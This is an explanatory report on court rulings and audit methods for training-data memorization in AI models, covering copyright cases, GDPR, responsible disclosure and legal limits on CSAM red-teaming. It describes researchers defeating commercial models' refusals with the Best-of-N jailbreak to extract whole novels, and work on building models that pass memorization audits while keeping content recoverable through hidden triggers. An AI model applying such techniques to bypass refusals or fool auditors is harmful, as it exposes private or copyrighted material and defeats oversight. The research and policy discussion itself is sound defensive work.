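A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the model's developer. Near the end of the proceedings, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*), but it continued to argue that the model itself was an infringing copy.

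The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that image generators can memorize pictures that appear many times in the training data, but Getty had not shown that this had happened to any of its works. She reasoned that an object can be an infringing copy only if it contains a copy at some point, as a memory chip does while it holds a file. She concluded that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

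She also adopted expert evidence that the training images took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The model therefore can't hold all the images, but it could still hold some. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had recovered 94 training images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the owner of one of those could have offered the court evidence that Getty lacked.

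Taylor Wessing's view that the outcomes in Munich and London differed mainly because of the evidence is only partly convincing. The English judge described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns, while the Munich court considered that description irrelevant. Someone who extracted a photograph from Stable Diffusion would have a much stronger case than Getty had, but might still have to persuade an English court that a model which can reproduce a picture also contains it. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

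### Fifty words in California

In the United States, extraction has mattered mostly as evidence about fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Even with prompts designed to force out memorized text, their expert got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any model. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books, which counted in Meta's favor on the most important question, whether the models harmed the market for the originals. The judge did not consider whether the weights were copies.

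Some of the outputs that GEMA relied on were shorter than 50 words. The outcomes differed because one court asked whether the outputs contained a protected part of a song, which can be as short as a line or two, while the other asked whether they could substitute for a novel, which 50 words could not.

The expert's result is also little evidence of what was in the weights. Cooper and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, although their measure includes text that is practically impossible to extract. Meta had also trained its models not to output memorized text. The judge counted this in the company's favor, but anyone can download Llama's weights and may be able to undo such training.

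In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, the authors did not allege that the chatbot Claude had given users copies of their books, so the court had no extraction results to weigh. A more recent appeal decision also leaves the question open. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the court upheld a ruling against the legal search company Ross Intelligence, but the infringement was training on another company's material.

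More than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI are pending. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts will find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would probably meet that test for Llama 3.1 70B, but most other books that researchers have tried to extract would not.

### When training use is in dispute

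GEMA did not have to prove that its lyrics were in the training data, but the Hungarian news website publisher Like Company did not have that advantage when it sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. The case is the first on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and advised the court not to answer the questions about training.

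Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it writes an answer, so an answer that resembles an article doesn't show that the model memorized it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Advocate General's opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), such an answer may still infringe a publisher's rights if it reuses the article's wording recognizably enough to replace it. To support a claim about memorization, the publisher would need a test like GEMA's, with web search turned off.

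The Advocate General added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. The full *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also has a section on the trained model itself, but he warns that some of his views on hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion does not bind the court, which will rule later.

### Who has to prove what

The table compares how far extraction results went in each setting.

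| Setting | Who bears the burden | What a hit can settle | What a null result can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under CNIL's method | The developer, who must show that re-identification is very unlikely | The GDPR covers the model, if the attack was realistic | Nothing alone, but it can support a claim of anonymity |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | The rights holder | The model contains that work | Not tested, since lyrics came out |
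| *Getty v. Stability AI* | The rights holder | Not tested, since Getty showed no memorized work | The claim fails for lack of evidence |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Meta for fair use, though the authors needed evidence of market harm | Possible market harm, if enough text comes out | Little sign that the model replaces the books |

A single successful attack has the widest effect under the GDPR. If a realistic attack recovers one patient's phone number, the GDPR applies to the whole model, whereas GEMA's successful copyright claim applied to only nine songs. Membership inference can also be enough under the GDPR, because learning that someone was in a cancer study may reveal a diagnosis. In a copyright case over a novel, it could at most help to show that the developer trained on the book, because it recovers none of the wording.

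A null result from a weak audit may leave both sides unable to prove their case. In the earlier example, the chance of memorization was still 20% after a null result. A developer could hardly tell CNIL that this chance is insignificant, but a publisher suing in England or the United States would normally have to show that memorization is more likely than not.

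## Does a better audit make a better attack?

An auditor who recovers a patient's phone number from a hospital's model has shown that the GDPR covers the model, but now also has the phone number. A stalker could have obtained it with the same search. Che and colleagues describe an extraction audit as the attacker's capability turned into an instrument.

The risk grows when auditors publish their code and findings. Code that extracts novels from a model can also extract patients' letters. A report that lists which passages the model reproduced shows other people which prompts to try, and a paper on what current audits miss shows a dishonest developer how to pass them.

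However, attackers can often find the methods themselves. When Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from commercial models, they overcame refusals with Best-of-N, an attack published in 2024 that sends randomly altered copies of a request until the model complies with one. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. They didn't try anything more sophisticated because Best-of-N worked so readily. Keeping their study secret would therefore have hidden little from a determined attacker.

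Keeping recovery methods secret also lets false claims of safety go unchallenged. If a hospital's model gives nonsense when asked for a deleted postcode, the hospital may sincerely believe that the postcode is gone. It would learn otherwise only if someone had published a method for recovering it.

### What only the auditor has

The table compares what an auditor working with the developer has with what outsiders have.

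| | Auditor working with the developer | Outsider, private weights | Outsider, downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and search code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Only by theft | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Control models trained without the suspected content | Yes | Approximations, using similar data | Approximations, unless the training data is public |

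Better search methods help both auditors and attackers, but better ways of scoring the results often help only auditors. Haim and colleagues, for instance, needed the training set to pick out their successful reconstructions. An auditor can use a control model to measure how often guessing succeeds, but the control model doesn't reveal any phone numbers. A score that works without the training data would help attackers too, because they could use it to separate real phone numbers from invented ones.

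Access to the weights gives an auditor an advantage over attackers only while the weights stay private. In the deleted-postcode experiments, Hu and colleagues gave their auditor the weights, details of the unlearning method and the questions about each person, but not the deleted answers. Someone who downloaded an unlearned model could attack it in much the same way. A hospital that plans to release its model should assume that attackers will run the best white-box audit available. If the hospital keeps the weights private, publishing that audit method does it much less harm.

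An independent auditor without the developer's cooperation has none of these advantages, and looks just like an attacker to the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that companies' usage policies generally forbid inputs that elicit undesirable outputs, and that companies can close violators' accounts or take legal action. The paper proposes protections for independent researchers who do this work in good faith.

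### How researchers have handled publication

Ahmed and colleagues followed the software security practice of giving companies time to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it. They found in August 2025 that their method worked, and on September 9 they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they would publish after 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the message. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chatbot, though the researchers don't say their warning was the reason. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

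A waiting period before disclosure is less useful for memorization than for ordinary software flaws. A company can add an output filter in 90 days, but removing a book from the weights requires unlearning or retraining. If the model is available for download, nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

The researchers released full comparisons between the extracted text and the original for only two books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain. A full comparison for *Harry Potter* would have put nearly the whole novel online. Readers can check the matching method on the two released books, but they would have to repeat the extraction to check the *Harry Potter* result, which may be impossible once the company retires the model.

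Che and colleagues published ways to build models that pass audits while the memorized content stays recoverable. They argue that auditors who use memorization measures to check compliance have to consider a developer who wants to cheat, so worst cases are the right ones to study. This is a good reason to publish. Hidden triggers are already known from backdoor attacks, and a dishonest developer could easily think of a hidden lookup without reading a paper, but an auditor might not think to check for either.

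Hu and colleagues invented the 400 people in their data. They explain that privacy laws such as the GDPR prohibit using or releasing real private data, and that invented records also avoid the ethical risks of handling it. They could therefore publish their code without helping anyone find a real person's address in their test models. The code could still help someone attack a hospital's model, but the researchers argue that reliable unlearning methods will emerge only if they are repeatedly tested against stronger auditors.

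### When a successful test is a crime

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest case because an auditor may break the law simply by getting a result. Most synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it, but Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that CSAM does harm as soon as it exists. Storing the output securely therefore doesn't solve the problem.

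The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated November 12, 2025, acknowledges that the law blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

Parliament has since passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a legal defence for authorized testers. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, by the Home Office minister (Hanson, 2025), adds to this list advice on grooming techniques, which a language model could produce. The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorization, or suspend or withdraw it.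 The regulations can also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to breach the conditions.

The power to make these regulations has been in force since June 29, 2026, but a tester is protected only after Parliament approves the regulations and the minister then authorizes that tester. Parliament does not vote on individual authorizations.

The Act also creates an offence of possessing, adapting or supplying a model optimized to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), investigators found a web page linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. Once the offence applies, an auditor who downloads such a model to find out whose likeness it holds could commit a crime before running any test. The testing defence could allow authorized organizations to possess these models.

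The defence covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material. An extraction test would probably qualify, since reproducing a training photograph creates a new copy of it. But to confirm a match, the auditor would also need access to the original photograph, so the regulations should specify who may hold these originals.

### The position in the United States

The law in the US is less settled. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some but not all AI-generated material of this kind. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, the federal statute Section 1466A covers images of fictional children if they are legally obscene. A tester can't know in advance whether an output will be legal. A memorized photograph of real abuse would be illegal in any case.

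*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who ran such tests. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but the exemption is no defence against federal charges. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) was still asking states for a safe harbor (legal protection for good-faith safety work) and the federal government for protection for tests that involve images.

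Mithani describes several possible solutions. Congress could pass a narrow safe harbor, or the Department of Justice could promise not to prosecute honest testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw such a promise. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that these would work on a large scale.

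Any exemption could attract offenders who pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's own employees and contractors. This would make abuse harder, but it would also let the company choose its auditors, so a journalist or academic who suspected the company of hiding a problem would remain unprotected. Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that a company will run the tests. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports a change in the law but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making its model safer.

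For now, companies often have to test with lawful substitutes. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology, reasons that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two. In one study, researchers removed about 94% of the training images of a concept, such as children, and the model could still combine it with another concept to show a child wearing glasses. An abusive output is therefore not evidence that the model memorized an abusive photograph.

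*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), by the industry group Tech Coalition, accepts that using lawful substitutes limits what tests can reveal. It also warns against judging a model by its number of failures, since 500 harmful outputs are 50% of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million. The warning is fair, but it also suits the companies the group represents. Outsiders can account for the amount of testing only if companies publish the number of attempts and the methods.

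To find out whether a model memorized known abuse images without generating anything, an auditor can check the training data against a database of such images. Many developers haven't done this kind of screening, according to a press release from Senator Cornyn on a bill about abuse imagery in training data. An organization allowed to hold the images could also run membership tests on the model, but simple tests can miss training images in diffusion models, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the images weren't in the training data.

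### What the safeguards cost

Planted or invented data is the safest material for an audit and the easiest for other researchers to check, but the results may not carry over to real content. Earlier research showed that storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision could restore general knowledge the model had supposedly forgotten. When Hu and colleagues tried this on their invented personal records, it recovered little. An auditor who had tested only one kind of content would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

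If the audit has to use real data, software can score the results without showing them to anyone. UK border officers use a scan that checks a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds and alerts the officer without displaying the images. The scan can't detect images missing from the police database. A similar tool could check a model's outputs, though it would have to recognize imperfect copies, and producing the outputs might still be illegal.

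Hidden scoring makes false hits harder to notice. Ho and colleagues found the inflated success rates for reconstructed faces only because they compared the pictures with photographs of the people they were meant to show. If nobody may look at the results, the auditor should at least publish the matching rule and its error rates on harmless examples. For phone numbers, a trusted person at the hospital could also check a random sample of the matches.

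Secure access to the weights allows a much more thorough audit without releasing the model. Hu and colleagues consider black-box tests far from adequate for verifying deletion. But readers can't repeat an audit that depends on secure access, and they have to trust an auditor to whom the developer gave access. A second team with the same access could check the work, preferably one that the developer did not choose.

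Limiting the release of audit tools makes sense when a tool gives attackers a substantial new ability. Limiting release would have achieved little for the book extractions, where the main step was to ask the model to continue the text. Fewer outsiders can also check a restricted tool, so its mistakes and blind spots may last longer. In many cases, a better compromise is to publish the method but keep the test items secret until the audit is over. The developer then can't prepare the model for those items, and readers can check them afterwards.

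Deleting the recovered material protects patients if someone later breaks into the auditor's computers, but it also destroys the evidence. GEMA could hardly have won its case in Munich if it had deleted the lyrics ChatGPT produced. An auditor can keep the prompts, settings and scores so another authorized team can repeat the test, as long as the model is still available. Even the prompts may need protection if they contain patients' names.

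An auditor who recovers abuse imagery may not be free to delete it immediately. The Tech Coalition states that companies must report illegal material found during testing to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, or to another relevant authority. A 2024 law requires companies to preserve for a year whatever they report to NCMEC. The coalition has created a reporting template that identifies material from tests, so investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect.
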